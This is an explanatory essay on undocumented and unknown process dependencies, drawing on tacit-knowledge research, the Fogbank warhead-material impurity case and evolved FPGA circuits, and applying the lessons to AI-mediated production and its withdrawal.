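# What Fogbank teaches about undocumented dependencies in AI-mediated production

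## Processes that depend on something nobody has recorded

An undocumented dependency is something a process needs in order to work but that appears in none of its records, specifications or tests. A specification states what the process must do and what its product must be, and an acceptance test checks whether the product is good enough to use. Factories, laboratories and software all have undocumented dependencies, and most do no harm. They matter when operators change something, or restart after some years, and the product fails even though everyone followed the instructions. This happened in the United States with Fogbank, a classified warhead material whose first makers had unknowingly relied on an impurity.

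The same thing could happen in AI-mediated production, where an AI system does the work, chooses the design or settings, or runs as a component of the process. If nobody knows all the reasons such a process works, the consequences of changing or losing it depend largely on who knew what while it was still running.

### Written, tacit and unknown

A process may depend on things that are written down, things that someone knows but has not written down and perhaps could not, and things that nobody knows, not even the people who run the process now or those who set it up. The last kind is an unknown dependency. It is also undocumented, but interviewing retired engineers will not reveal it.

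The physical chemist Michael Polanyi coined the term "tacit knowledge" for the unwritten knowledge that people have. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with the "things that we know but cannot tell". Polanyi could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. He thought that people can describe what they attend to, but are unsure, or quite ignorant, of the things they merely rely on while attending to something else.

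The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who failed in the laboratory because they lacked tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) follows physicists who were trying to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire's quality factor, or Q, which expresses how slowly a crystal's vibrations die away. For about 20 years, a group at Moscow State University had claimed values of up to 400 million. Laboratories in the United States, Australia and Scotland tried to match this, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got past about 50 million.

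The difficulty was in hanging the crystal. Energy leaks out through the thread that holds it, so the result depends on the thread, the clamp above it and the grease where thread and crystal touch. The group at Glasgow University had been using steel piano wire. A visiting Russian used fine Chinese silk, which he sometimes greased by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. This worked for some of the Glasgow physicists, but others had skin that was too dry. He also kept making tiny adjustments for days, when his hosts would have accepted the number they had. During his second visit to Glasgow, the measured value passed 100 million. A book by the Moscow group had already described part of the method. It recommended a fatty film such as pork fat and included a drawing of the very short suspension, but a reader could easily take the drawing for a mere schematic.

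Collins sorts such knowledge by the reason it stays unwritten. People may conceal it, not realize that a colleague needs to be told, or be able to show it but not describe it, as with the right amount of grease. A later essay of his, *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, groups the cases by whether anybody could write the knowledge down. People can write down what they have kept secret or never thought to mention once somebody asks. Bodily skills could also be written down, in principle, if science comes to understand them. Collins sees no way at present to write down judgments that rest on membership of a society, such as a master baker's sense of how good a loaf has to be.

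Collins's 2001 list includes unrecognized knowledge, in which an experimenter does something a certain way without realizing that it matters, and a visitor picks up the habit without realizing it either. The process then survives the move to a new laboratory, though nobody can say what it needs. An unknown dependency can pass from one person to the next this way, but only if the next person is there to pick up the habit.

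### When nobody is left to ask

Glasgow could invite a Russian who had the missing knowledge. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi asked what would happen to a technology if no such person existed. They argued that if people stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned how from the old, the weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented. Later engineers could build them again, but they would be reinventing more than copying.

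The paper, reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie 1996), draws on interviews with nearly fifty current and former members of the weapons laboratories and on the history of the Soviet and British bombs. Designers said that a newcomer who knew the right physics needed about five years to become useful. One had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and had given up. In 1945 the Soviet bomb team received a detailed diagram and description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs and set out to copy it. This took four years, slightly longer than the original had taken. Britain had more help, because about twenty of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Some of them wrote a working manual from memory, but Britain still needed five years. None of the returning scientists knew how to make a crucible that would hold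 molten plutonium without reacting with it.

These dates are weaker evidence than they look. The Soviet Union had to build a whole atomic industry in those four years, and the British project was short of money and of staff whom other departments would not release. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the interviews are biased too, because some of the designers' testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, which would have threatened their work. They also concede that later teams gain a lot from knowing that the thing can be done, and that related industries keep some of the relevant skills alive. The evidence still supports the fairly modest claim that a full set of documents can leave its readers with years of experiment to do.

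In every one of these cases, somebody had known how. *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability, Weapon Remanufacture* (Miller, Brown and Alonso, 1987), from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes two cases where apparently nobody did. Two warheads, the remanufactured W68 and the W84, gave smaller explosions in tests than experienced designers had predicted from the production specifications. The laboratory allowed for the minor differences it knew of between the development and production versions, but still could not explain the shortfall. Miller and colleagues concluded that some production details that mattered had gone unspecified and that nobody had yet identified them, adding that "a perfect specification has never yet been written".

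The Livermore designers were also arguing for more tests, and their diagnosis was a guess. They predicted a warhead's yield with computer models that they themselves called approximate, so the missing piece may have been in the physics rather than the manufacturing. *No Serious Problems*, by the Los Alamos Study Group, a disarmament group in New Mexico, argued that American warheads in general tolerate minor variations in manufacture and that no serious technical obstacle prevents making them again. Both views could be right, since a product can tolerate most variations and still be sensitive to one. The Livermore case still shows how hard it is to identify an unknown dependency. The designers were alive and experienced and had the paperwork, but they could only say that something was missing.

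### Why good records can miss it

Better records help with tacit knowledge, at least the part that somebody could write down if asked. But they can fail completely when a process depends on something nobody knows about, even if the record-keeper is careful.

Suppose the output of a process is *y* = *f*(*x*, *z*), where *x* is everything the operators vary and record, and *z* is a condition that has had the same value, *z*₀, for as long as the process has run. Every entry in the records is then a pair of *x* and *f*(*x*, *z*₀). Any function *g* that agrees with *f* when *z* = *z*₀ fits these entries exactly as well as *f* does, however much the two differ at other values of *z*. The records are therefore equally consistent with *z* having no effect and with a small change in *z* ruining the product.

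Ten thousand more entries of the same kind would make the estimate of *f*(*x*, *z*₀) more precise but would provide no information about the effect of *z*. Adding measurements of *z* to the records does not help either if the value is the same in every row. This limit applies both to a person reading the logbook and to a machine-learning model fitted to it. The model can produce a prediction for a new value of *z*, but that prediction comes from assumptions built into the model rather than from anything that happened in the plant.

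A factory can discover that its process depends on *z* in two ways. It can vary *z* on purpose and see what happens, but somebody has to suspect *z* first, and countless things in a factory have never varied, such as the building, the water and the supplier's supplier. It can also use knowledge from a place where *z* did vary. An AI system that has read widely may well suggest *z*, because other people have had the same trouble and written about it. For a secret or new process, there may be no such account to draw on.

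### An invented bakery

This example and its numbers are made up. A bakery varies the time its dough rises, *x*, in minutes, and records the height of the loaves, *y*, in centimeters. Loaves pass its acceptance test and are sold if they are at least 10 cm tall. Years of records fit the line *y* = 7 + 0.05*x* perfectly, and the standard 80 minutes gives 11 cm. The dough also needs minerals from the town's tap water, which has always contained 150 milligrams of them per liter. Nobody at the bakery has ever thought about the minerals.

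Then the owner fits a filter, to protect the coffee machine, and the minerals drop to 50. Three rules, all in perfect agreement with the old records, give three different forecasts for the standard loaf:

| Rule (*z* is minerals in mg per liter) | Height before the filter | Height after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Minerals have no effect: *y* = 7 + 0.05*x* | 11 cm | 11 cm |
| Fewer minerals, lower loaf: *y* = 7 + 0.05*x* − 0.02(150 − *z*) | 11 cm | 9 cm |
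| Fewer minerals, higher loaf: *y* = 7 + 0.05*x* + 0.01(150 − *z*) | 11 cm | 12 cm |

In this invented town, the middle rule is true. The loaves come out at 9 cm and fail the test. The baker checks the recipe, the flour, the clock and the oven, and they all match the records. A model trained on the rising times and heights would keep forecasting 11 cm.

Suppose the baker now lets the dough rise longer. At 120 minutes the loaves are back at 11 cm, the acceptance test passes, and everyone stops looking for the cause. The bakery has restored its product without learning what went wrong, and its process has a new undocumented dependency on the filter. If somebody removes the filter next year, the loaves will rise to 13 cm. If the baker had recorded when the filter was installed, the records would hold two values of *z*, and a morning of baking with and without the filter would show whether it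 was responsible.

### Where AI comes in, and how people drop it

AI can have three roles in production, and one system can have more than one of them at once.

- Doing the task. The AI writes the program, keeps the accounts or, in the bakery, works the dough.
- Choosing the design or settings. The AI picks the recipe and the rising time, and people or ordinary machines then bake the bread.
- Running as a component. A model watches each loaf through a camera and decides when it leaves the oven, so no bread comes out without it.

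Where an unrecorded dependency can arise varies with the AI's role. An AI that does the task may work in some regular way that the product depends on, much like the habits in Collins's laboratories, but no apprentice works beside it to pick them up. In software, the people responsible may also understand less and less of what the program does, which some engineers call cognitive debt. When an AI chooses settings, they remain after it is gone, possibly without any explanation. They may depend on conditions that never changed during its search, such as water with 150 milligrams of minerals. When an AI is one component of a process, the rest of the process can adjust to its quirks. For example, if the camera model tends to leave loaves in the oven a little too long, the bakers may learn to make the dough a little wetter and never mention it.

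Withdrawal means ending the use of an AI system, whether by choice, by order or because the supply fails. People then need a fallback, a way of doing the work without the system. They can drop an AI system in three ways.

The operators can replace the model with another one. The new model may pass the same acceptance tests but differ in ways the tests don't cover. For example, a different camera model might take the bread out on time but leave wet dough raw in the middle. The operators can also return the work to people, who will need a good deal of tacit knowledge as well as the written instructions. If the staff who had that knowledge have left, the operators are in the same position as the British scientists who had their manual but no crucible.

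Or they can keep the AI's output and stop further AI changes, leaving the program, recipe or settings exactly as they are. This is the safest course at first, because everything that has never varied stays the same. It becomes less safe as suppliers, equipment and regulations change and somebody has to adapt the design without knowing which parts matter. It also works poorly when the AI is a component of the process, like the bakery's camera model, which makes a new decision for every loaf. The bakery could turn the model's past decisions into a fixed timetable, but the timetable would not respond to the loaf in the oven.

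## Fogbank and the impurity nobody knew was needed

Fogbank is the code name of a material in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarine-launched missiles. When the United States wanted more of it in 2000, the plant that had made it was gone, so operators could no longer keep the old process exactly as it was. Fogbank's composition, purpose and production method are secret, but officials have published enough about the attempt to make it again to show how a factory could work from its records, purify more thoroughly than before and end up with a worse product.

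Most of the evidence comes from two official publications of 2009. *Nuclear Weapons*, an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), covers the schedule, cost and management. The technical explanation comes from *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a two-page article in a journal of Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs the nuclear parts of the W76. TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, a later piece on a defense news site, quotes and summarizes the Los Alamos article.

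### From closure to the first new warhead

The Y-12 National Security Complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank from 1975 until 1989, when workers finished the last of the original W76 warheads. In the early 1990s the government decided to end production for good. Y-12 dismantled the facility, except for a pilot plant that could make small amounts for tests. Nobody had yet planned to refurbish the W76.

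The plans changed because the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons underground in 1992. Designers could no longer test a new warhead by exploding one, so the government chose to keep the old warheads and replace their parts as they aged. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the stockpile, started refurbishing the W76, which required new Fogbank.

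GAO found that NNSA had few records of the process from the 1980s and that almost everyone who knew how to run it had retired or left. The Los Alamos article also reports this loss of experienced people and, according to TWZ, describes how staff reconstructed the process from historical records and had to put up a new building that met modern health and safety requirements.

The new facility at Y-12 opened about a year late. In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with the final batches of Fogbank. The agency had no usable material, and the first refurbished warhead was due that September. NNSA launched an emergency effort called "Code Blue", which made Fogbank a priority for the design laboratories and the production plants. The effort did not succeed in time, and NNSA delayed the first warhead by a year.

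The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) recounts an NNSA announcement that Y-12 had been making Fogbank successfully since the spring of 2008. NNSA completed the first refurbished W76 in September 2008 and the last in December 2018.

Accounts differ on when Code Blue began. GAO describes it as an attempt to meet the September 2007 deadline, which puts its start between March and September. Jonathan Last's *The Fog of War* (Washington Examiner, 2009) says NNSA raised the project to Code Blue in September 2007. GAO's order of events is easier to believe, because an effort to meet a September deadline is unlikely to have begun that month, and GAO's auditors had interviewed officials at NNSA, the laboratories and the plants. Last may have meant a formal upgrade of work already under way.

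Last also writes that NNSA found a workable process about a year after September 2007, several months later than NNSA's own date, and delivered the first warhead to the Navy seven months after that, which would be about April 2009. But a Navy spokesman said in May 2009 that the Navy had not received any. Some retellings confuse finishing a warhead at the plant with delivering it to the Navy. By August 2009, NNSA was denying that Fogbank had anything to do with late deliveries.

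### Why the purer material failed

The Los Alamos explanation comes down to four steps:

1. The old process included a purification, which left some of a particular impurity behind.
2. The impurity subtly changed the structure of the material.
3. A later production step relied on this changed structure. Nobody had documented the change, tested for it or controlled it.
4. The new process purified more thoroughly and removed more of the impurity. The structure came out differently, and the quality of the final product fell.

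The old plant depended on an impurity without anyone knowing it. Its purification process happened to leave enough of the impurity behind for as long as the operators kept using that process.

An ordinary quality check would be unlikely to catch this. Purity requirements normally set a maximum for an impurity but no minimum, because people usually think of impurities as something to remove. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a specification allows at most 5 units of an impurity and a later step needs at least 2. The old purification leaves 3 units, which satisfies both, but the new one leaves only 1. An engineer who compared the purity test results would conclude that the new purification was an improvement, since every new batch passes by a wider margin. Those batches then fail at the later step.

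In the notation of the bakery example, the impurity is *z*, and the new plant lowered it by accident. This ruined the batches, but it also gave investigators a second process to compare with the first, something the original makers apparently never had.

The two processes were hard to compare because they differed in many ways at once. The building and staff were new, and the equipment had to satisfy different safety rules. Any of these changes could have caused a bad batch. The team carried out a root cause investigation, a systematic search backward from a failure to its cause, and traced the problem to the impurity.

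The new team saw that its bad batches resembled failures the original scientists had noted decades earlier, which seems to have helped. The resemblance suggested that the material had always been prone to this problem, and that inexperienced workers or unfamiliar machines did not fully explain it. The impurity may also have varied a little in the old plant, and the first makers may have seen the effects without finding the cause. But similar failures can have different causes, so the resemblance alone does not prove either explanation.

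The W76 warheads then in service contained Fogbank from the old plant, so they could also have supplied reference samples, at least in principle. Neither GAO's report nor TWZ's summary of the Los Alamos article mentions a comparison with such samples.

Once the team understood the impurity's role, it worked out how much the process needed, added that amount in a separate production step and monitored the level. Returning to the old purification might also have produced good Fogbank, but the amount of impurity would still have depended on how thoroughly that step cleaned the material. With a separate step, operators can purify as thoroughly as they like and then add back what the later step needs. Unlike the baker in the earlier example, who let the dough rise for longer, the team also turned an unknown dependency into a requirement with a specified amount.

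This account is probably right, but outsiders cannot check it. Los Alamos did not name the impurity or publish measurements from the good and bad batches. The impurity may not have been the only problem. GAO found that work at the pilot plant in 2004 had already shown that certain techniques significantly affected quality, and NNSA had adjusted the process in response. The best evidence that the team found the main cause is that production worked after it changed the process accordingly.

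### The plan for the risk and how it failed

At the start of the W76 program, NNSA listed the manufacture of Fogbank among the highest risks and planned three measures in response: open the new facility early, use the pilot plant to practice in the meantime, and develop an alternate material that was easier to make. According to GAO, NNSA carried out none of them properly.

NNSA judged that it would need two years to test and perfect the process. It set March 2005 as the facility's opening date and worked backward to a construction schedule, which left no allowance for delays. The schedule was optimistic for the first new manufacturing facility at Y-12 in 30 years. The contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety guidelines applied until a late stage, when NNSA told the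 contractor to follow stricter rules for nuclear facilities, which required equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather. The manager of the W76 program could not settle the dispute because the construction project answered to a different office. The manager took the problem to headquarters, which did not resolve it.

The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003. NNSA then moved the money to other warheads with higher priority. It paid for more work in 2004, when it expected the new facility to be late. That work showed how much certain techniques mattered, but NNSA did less of it than planned.

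More practice might have exposed the impurity problem early, though this depends on details that are not public. The pilot plant would have had to use material purified the new way, and someone would have had to carry the result through the later step that relied on the changed structure. A trial that stopped before that step would have looked like a success.

NNSA considered the alternate material in 2000 but dropped the idea, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. Its own review of the earlier W87 warhead refurbishment had warned against this reasoning, which it summed up as "we did it before so we can do it again". NNSA also had better reasons. Los Alamos could not yet show conclusively with its computer models that the alternate would behave exactly like Fogbank, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank because the material had a record of successful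 nuclear tests.

The Navy's argument makes sense for a material with unknown dependencies. A nuclear test exercises everything in the warhead, including features nobody has identified, whereas a computer model includes only what its developers thought to put in. But those tests had used Fogbank from the old plant. Nobody had tested a warhead with the purer version, which turned out to differ in a way that mattered. By rebuilding the process, NNSA had partly given up the test record that made the Navy want Fogbank.

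NNSA returned to the alternate material in March 2007, when it could not make usable Fogbank. Computer models had improved by then, and Los Alamos officials expected to certify the material by the end of 2009. GAO thought NNSA would have known much sooner whether the alternate could replace Fogbank if it had worked on the material steadily since 2000. If the alternate had been ready in 2007, the impurity would not have affected the schedule, although the alternate could have had unknown dependencies of its own.

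The delay to the new facility passed straight through to the rest of the program:

| Event | Original plan | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| New facility starts work | March 2005 | About March 2006 |
| First refurbished W76 | September 2007 | September 2008 |
| Navy begins replacing old warheads | April 2008 | Put off to April 2009, then missed |

NNSA had allowed 30 months between opening the facility and finishing the first warhead, and it took about that long. Before anyone knew there was an impurity to find, NNSA had also estimated that learning to make Fogbank would take two years, and it did, from about March 2006 to the spring of 2008. Some of this was luck, and the second year included an emergency effort that might not have happened under less pressure. Still, the estimate was good, and NNSA's mistake was to start a year late without moving the deadline.

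### What the delay cost

GAO put the cost overrun at $69 million. NNSA spent $22 million of that on solving the production problems, $23 million on developing the alternate material, and $24 million on keeping the Pantex plant in Texas ready to assemble the warheads while it waited for parts. Part of the Pantex money went to maintaining the skills of the technicians who would do the assembly.

Many retellings give a total of $92 million because they add the $23 million for the alternate material to the $69 million, which already includes it. Last may have encouraged this mistake in the Washington Examiner by writing that NNSA spent "an additional $69 million" before it found a workable process. The Washington Post gave the $23 million as the cost of the facility, according to a footnote in the Federation of American Scientists' *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* (2009).

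Even the correct figure covers only the overrun, not the full cost of recovering the ability to make Fogbank. It leaves out what NNSA had already planned to spend, and GAO's breakdown does not list the new building. A total would be hard to work out because NNSA kept changing how it counted. Its estimate for the whole W76 program went from $2.1 billion in fiscal year 2004 to $6.2 billion in 2005 and $2.7 billion in 2006, as the number of warheads and the accounting rules changed. The overrun is between 1 and 3 percent of these estimates.

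The year's delay also had consequences not counted in the $69 million. The Navy had to replace aging parts in its old warheads while it waited for the new ones. NNSA planned to catch up by producing more warheads each year than it had intended, which left less room for error. Production officials warned that they might not manage this without extra resources.

### Whether anyone lost knowledge

GAO's explanation is that NNSA no longer knew how to make Fogbank because the records were sparse and the experts had left. This accounts for a good deal, since NNSA had to reconstruct a process that its predecessors had run for over a decade. Some of what it learned from the pilot plant in 2004 may well have been common knowledge at Y-12 in the 1980s.

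Even with complete records and help from every retired engineer, the new team could not have learned from them that the process needed the impurity. The first makers had used the right purification process without knowing why it was right. The need for the impurity was therefore new knowledge, although Los Alamos titled its article *Lost Knowledge Regained*.

The retired engineers might still have been useful. Their colleagues had noted similar failures, yet the old plant kept producing acceptable Fogbank, so some of the engineers may have known a practical way around the problem. They might also have objected to a change in the purification simply because they had never done it that way. Collins found that experimenters can pass on a habit without realizing that it matters, and such a habit would have preserved the impurity.

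Nobody knew the impurity was needed, so better archiving could not have preserved that fact. Archiving a full chemical analysis of old batches, or keeping samples of them as some chip and drug makers do, might have let someone work it out later. The new team would then have had something to measure against once it suspected that the old and new material were different.

NNSA rejected GAO's explanation. In an August 2009 Q&A, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reprinted, the agency said it "did not lose the recipe for Fogbank or forget how to produce it". It admitted that the retirement of many experienced people had complicated the work, but it considered the other challenges normal for starting production of a technically complex material.

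NNSA has a point about the recipe, if that means the written instructions, because staff found enough in the historical records to reconstruct a process. But if a competent team follows a recipe and gets a bad batch, the recipe is missing something, and NNSA doesn't mention this in its answer. The claim that NNSA never forgot how to produce Fogbank is harder to defend. After the new facility opened, its staff needed about two years to make Fogbank successfully, so the knowledge NNSA still had was not enough.

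The same document claims several times that the new Fogbank is as good as the original, "if not better", because it meets its design requirements. That would have been weak evidence in 2006, since those requirements had never covered the impurity, which mattered most. The evidence is stronger now because the team monitors the impurity, but it still cannot rule out a second unknown dependency, since batches are checked only against written requirements.

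NNSA had reasons to sound reassuring. A few days earlier, the Washington Post had presented Fogbank as proof that the nuclear weapons program lacked trained workers and modern facilities, while senators were pressing for more money to modernize it. The Post's critics also had a stake in the argument. *More Fog on FOGBANK* (2009), from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, objected to that campaign for new weapons and facilities. It replied that poor planning and incompetent management at NNSA had contributed at least as much to the trouble as any shortage of staff or buildings. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* took the Los Alamos article as proof that restoring production had only required some emphasis, and that existing programs could maintain the stockpile until disarmament.

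GAO's findings strongly support the management explanation. The auditors noted that the one-year delay in opening the facility almost exactly matched the program's one-year delay, and they concluded that NNSA might have avoided the overruns if it had followed its own plan. The dates make this plausible. NNSA found the bad batches about a year after the facility opened and was producing good Fogbank about a year after that. If the facility had opened on time and the work had gone at the same pace, NNSA would have found the bad batches in early 2006 and solved the problem in the spring of 2007, months before the first warhead was due.

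But good management would not have prevented the bad batches, because a facility that opened in March 2005 would have used the same purification and removed the same impurity. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's account, in which NNSA only had to pay more attention, also omits that somebody had to discover a requirement that no earlier maker of Fogbank had known about. Attention and money sped up that search. The new team could carry it out because it had a working plant, design laboratories and a customer who could wait a year.

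The management problems lasted longer than the chemical one. GAO made nine recommendations, six to NNSA and three to the Department of Defense, and later closed two as not implemented, according to its web page for *Nuclear Weapons* (2009). One was that NNSA set realistic schedules with time for unexpected technical problems, and GAO found the same scheduling weakness in four later warhead and bomb programs. The other was that managers of new facilities coordinate with the managers of the weapons that needed them. In March 2020 Allison Bawden, a GAO director, reminded Congress of Fogbank because future weapons would need explosives that NNSA had not made at scale since 1993. None of the nine recommendations deals with recording how a material is made or keeping samples of it.

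## Designs found by optimizers: an evolved circuit and a Google scheduling rule

The first makers of Fogbank came to depend on an impurity by accident. Such a dependency is less accidental when the design comes from an optimizer, a program that tries many designs and keeps those that score best in a test, whether or not anyone knows why they work. The best evidence comes from a small electronic circuit built in the 1990s, whose maker could switch off parts to see which ones mattered.

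### A circuit bred on a real chip

Adrian Thompson's *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996) describes the experiment, which he ran at the University of Sussex. He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip that a computer can rewire by writing bits into its memory. The circuit was confined to a 10 by 10 corner of the chip's 64 by 64 cells. Each cell could apply a simple logical function to signals from its four neighbors, and could also pass signals straight through. A string of 1,800 bits configured the hundred cells.

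The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. An engineer would normally give it a clock or an external component that charges at a known rate, but Thompson allowed neither. The cells react within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a millisecond. The circuit therefore had to measure times about five orders of magnitude longer than its cells' reaction times, which many people thought was impossible.

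The search was a genetic algorithm, which imitates breeding:

1. Make 50 random strings of 1,800 bits.
2. Load each string onto the real chip, play it ten half-second tones, five of each kind in random order, and score the output.
3. Copy the best string unchanged into the next generation.
4. Breed the other 49 from parents picked by rank, so that the best string can expect twice as many offspring as a middling one. Splice two parents together with probability 0.7, then flip a few random bits, 2.7 per string on average.
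5. Go back to step 2 with the new strings.

For each tone, the equipment added up the output voltage over the half second. If *A* is the total for the five 1 kHz tones and *B* the total for the five 10 kHz tones, the score was |*k*₁*A* − *k*₂*B*| / 10, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants. The score was high when the output differed a lot between the two frequencies, in either direction. The constants had to differ slightly because the measuring equipment responded a little differently to each frequency. With both set to 1, a circuit that just wired its input to its output received a small undeserved score, and the search got stuck on such circuits.

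The best of the first 50 circuits put out a constant 5 volts whatever the tone. After 220 generations, the best one mostly copied its input. The last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100, and Thompson let the search run to generation 5,000, for a total of about 250,000 five-second trials over two to three weeks.

### Cells with no connection to the output

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson first traced every path that led to the output. Only about half of the cells and wires were on such a path. He then wrote a program that picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, scored the circuit again, and kept the clamp if the score did not drop. In the end, there were 32 cells he could not clamp without making the circuit worse.

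Some of those 32 cells had no connected path to the output. Clamping one in the top-left corner caused only a stray pulse or a short delay when the tone changed, and he had to watch an oscilloscope for several minutes to see it. But clamping one in the bottom right crippled the circuit. Nothing used that cell's own result, although two working connections ran through it. He suspected that such cells affected their neighbors through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

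He and a colleague later studied the circuit for much longer and found that the unconnected cells lay on or next to the route of some timing-critical signals, and probably fine-tuned the delays. The whole circuit went still while the input was high, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the input dropping, the output reflected how long the input had been high. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips reproduced this. They guessed that charge slowly built up or leaked away somewhere in the chip where no diagram showed any storage.

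They never fully explained the circuit, but they did learn that it was very unlikely to start malfunctioning after months of normal operation, because it returned to the same state in every cycle.

Thompson also changed the conditions. During the search, the chip's case had stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Temperature within the range of the search | Perfect |
| Heated to 43.0°C with a 60-watt bulb | Output no longer steady for the 10 kHz tone |
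| Cooled to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows | Output no longer steady for the 1 kHz tone |
| Same bits loaded into another region of the chip | Score down by about 7% |

On a different chip of the same model, the circuit also did worse.

The temperature drifted over about 10 degrees during the search, and the finished circuit worked over that range. The search always used the same region of the chip, and the circuit was less tolerant of being moved to another. In the notation of the bakery example, temperature and region were each a *z*, but only temperature had varied, and only a little.

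The 1,800 bits are a complete record of the design, but somebody could copy every one correctly and still get a worse circuit. That makes the circuit a stricter case than Fogbank, where people could reasonably blame thin records.

The repair was quick, though. Another member of the final population, which had not been the best in the old region, came within 0.1% of perfect in the new one. After 100 more generations, which would have taken about seven hours at the original pace, performance was perfect again. But the repair could not have been made from the winning design alone, because it needed the rest of the population, the test equipment and the search program.

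### Newer chips and larger failures

A skeptic might attribute the modest 7% loss to the chip, a beta-test part from 1996. Xilinx later discontinued that series, and most FPGA makers now encrypt the format of the configuration bits, which largely ended this kind of experiment. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter revived it on a current chip whose format outsiders had worked out (*Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, 2021).

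They evolved an oscillator, a circuit that produces regular pulses, and loaded it onto three other chips of the same model. On two it gave no output, and on the third it ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude, until the output died. In a refrigerator at 7°C, the circuit did nothing for several minutes and started only as the chip approached its usual working temperature.

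For comparison, Whitley and colleagues had loaded a simple hand-made oscillator onto four chips, and it ran on all of them at frequencies within 6% of each other. This suggests that small differences between chips can have a large effect on an evolved circuit. However, they tested only one evolved circuit, and its frequency wandered by as much as 100 Hz even on its home chip. A year later, *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reported a successful repeat of the tone experiment itself on modern hardware.

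### The oscillator that picked up radio

A circuit can also depend on things that are not part of it. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, a 2002 paper by Bird and Layzell, describes attempts to evolve an oscillator from ten transistors and a board of programmable switches. The circuit was meant to oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that would normally set the timing. Transistors wired at random almost never oscillate, so the score also rewarded any strong output signal, to give the search somewhere to start.

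Ten of the 20 runs produced a real oscillator within 1% of the target. Other circuits scored well by amplifying radio waves from computers in the laboratory, but an oscilloscope showed that they weren't oscillating steadily. The copper tracks on the board served as an aerial, and an open, supposedly disconnected switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs. The test sampled the output for only two milliseconds, and the radio signal was steady enough over that time to pass.

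The real oscillators also had dependencies. When the experimenters swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by up to 30%. Some circuits stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and heavily filtered mains. Reloading these circuits made them work again, whether the iron was on or off, but only if the switches were set in the original order. In earlier experiments, circuits had used the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to ground, and failed without it.

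Bird and Layzell confirmed the oscilloscope's role with a simulation, in which the circuit worked once they added a resistance to represent the instrument. The failure involving the soldering iron is well documented, but its explanation is less certain. Bird and Layzell could say only that the circuit was apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in its power supply, and perhaps to some charge left behind when the switches were set.

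*Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) describes a Bell Labs team's circuits that passed a frequency test by aliasing. They ran at a multiple of the target frequency, which an instrument that samples too seldom records as the target itself. Their frequency also varied with temperature and from one piece of silicon to another.

### Why selection keeps fragile designs

An optimizer compares designs only by their score under the conditions of the test, *z*₀. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has to choose between two circuits:

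| Design | Score on the test chip | Score on other chips |
|---|---|---|
| Sturdy | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Fragile | 1.00 | 0.40 |

When designs are tested on only one chip, the fragile design wins because it uses something peculiar to that chip, and the search does not penalize this. A human designer would usually avoid it, though not always out of foresight. Thompson explains that people can design a complicated circuit only by dividing it into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other. Those restrictions rule out most of the odd physical effects, so the circuit can't make use of them. His search worked without the restrictions and produced a circuit that he thought was much smaller than a person would have needed.

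So the dependency and the efficiency can have the same source. As far as the public record shows, nobody at Y-12 chose the old purification process because it left some impurity behind. An optimizer that could vary the purification and was scored on the finished Fogbank might well have settled on the right amount of impurity, and its operators would have known no more about the reason than the original makers did.

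The remedy is to vary the conditions during the search. If half of the tests use other chips, the fragile design averages 0.70 and loses. With these numbers, it still wins unless the other chips account for more than one test in twelve. Scoring each design by its worst result would make even a few such tests enough, but it would also reject designs over conditions that may hardly ever occur.

Thompson proposed something like this in 1996. He would test each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages. He then built the equipment, which he called the Evolvatron. *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998) describes an experiment in which he took the final population of the tone experiment and let it evolve further on five chips, held at the limits of the conditions he wanted it to tolerate.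 These conditions included temperature, power supply, packaging and position on the chip. The circuits became more robust in four cases out of five.

*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) went further by giving the search a 6 MHz clock signal that it could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock and behaved in an ordinary digital simulation exactly as it did on the chip, even though nothing required the search to follow the rules of digital design. It seems that once a design had to work under many conditions, the effects a simulator leaves out were no longer worth using. This is encouraging, because a design that works in simulation probably depends only on things that engineers already model. However, this was a single task, and the search had the help of a clock.

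Temperature, voltage and the choice of chip are obvious things to vary, but few people would think to include a soldering iron. Thompson acknowledged that no one could test every combination, but hoped that a search would produce general solutions more easily than specialized ones.

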